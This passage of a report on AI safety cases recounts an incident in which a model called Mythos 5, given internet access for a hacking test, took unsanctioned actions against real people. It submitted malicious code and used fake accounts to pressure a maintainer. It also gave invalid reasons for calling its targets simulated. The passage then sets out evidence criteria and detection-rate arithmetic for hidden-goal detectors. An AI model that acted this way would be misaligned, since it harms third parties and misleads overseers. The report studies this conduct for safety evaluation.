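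Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a different incident, from tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst instance, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

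In AISI's own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation, questioned the model and examined its reasoning. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

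Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Under this advice, a safety case can count the misbehaviour against the model without first establishing what the model believed. A developer who wanted to excuse the misbehaviour as an honest mistake would need evidence of what the model believed beyond the model's own reasoning.

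### Criteria for the evidence

Lee, Zhu and colleagues include quality criteria in their evidence template to make a safety case robust, traceable and sufficient. Sufficiency here describes the safety case as a whole, not the parts of a model that an explanation names. They also propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check whether a safety case is complete and consistent, whether its evidence is authentic and whether the safeguards it describes still work.

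Traceability would require that a reviewer can follow the link from a particular risk to a detector of hidden goals, and then to the detector's test results. The reviewer would need to know which version of the model the developer tested, what reading counts as an alarm and which model organisms the detector missed. Robustness would require the detector to work on model organisms built in several ways. The developer would also have to repeat the tests after updating the model, because an update can change the activations the detector reads.

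How much evidence is enough depends on how much risk is acceptable. With the same 5% prior and 2% false-alarm rate, a detector has to catch at least 81% of misaligned models for its silence to bring the risk below 1%, and more than 98% to bring it below 0.1%. To be 95% confident of the higher rate, a developer would have to test about 160 model organisms without a miss. The result would apply to natural misalignment only if the detector worked equally well there.
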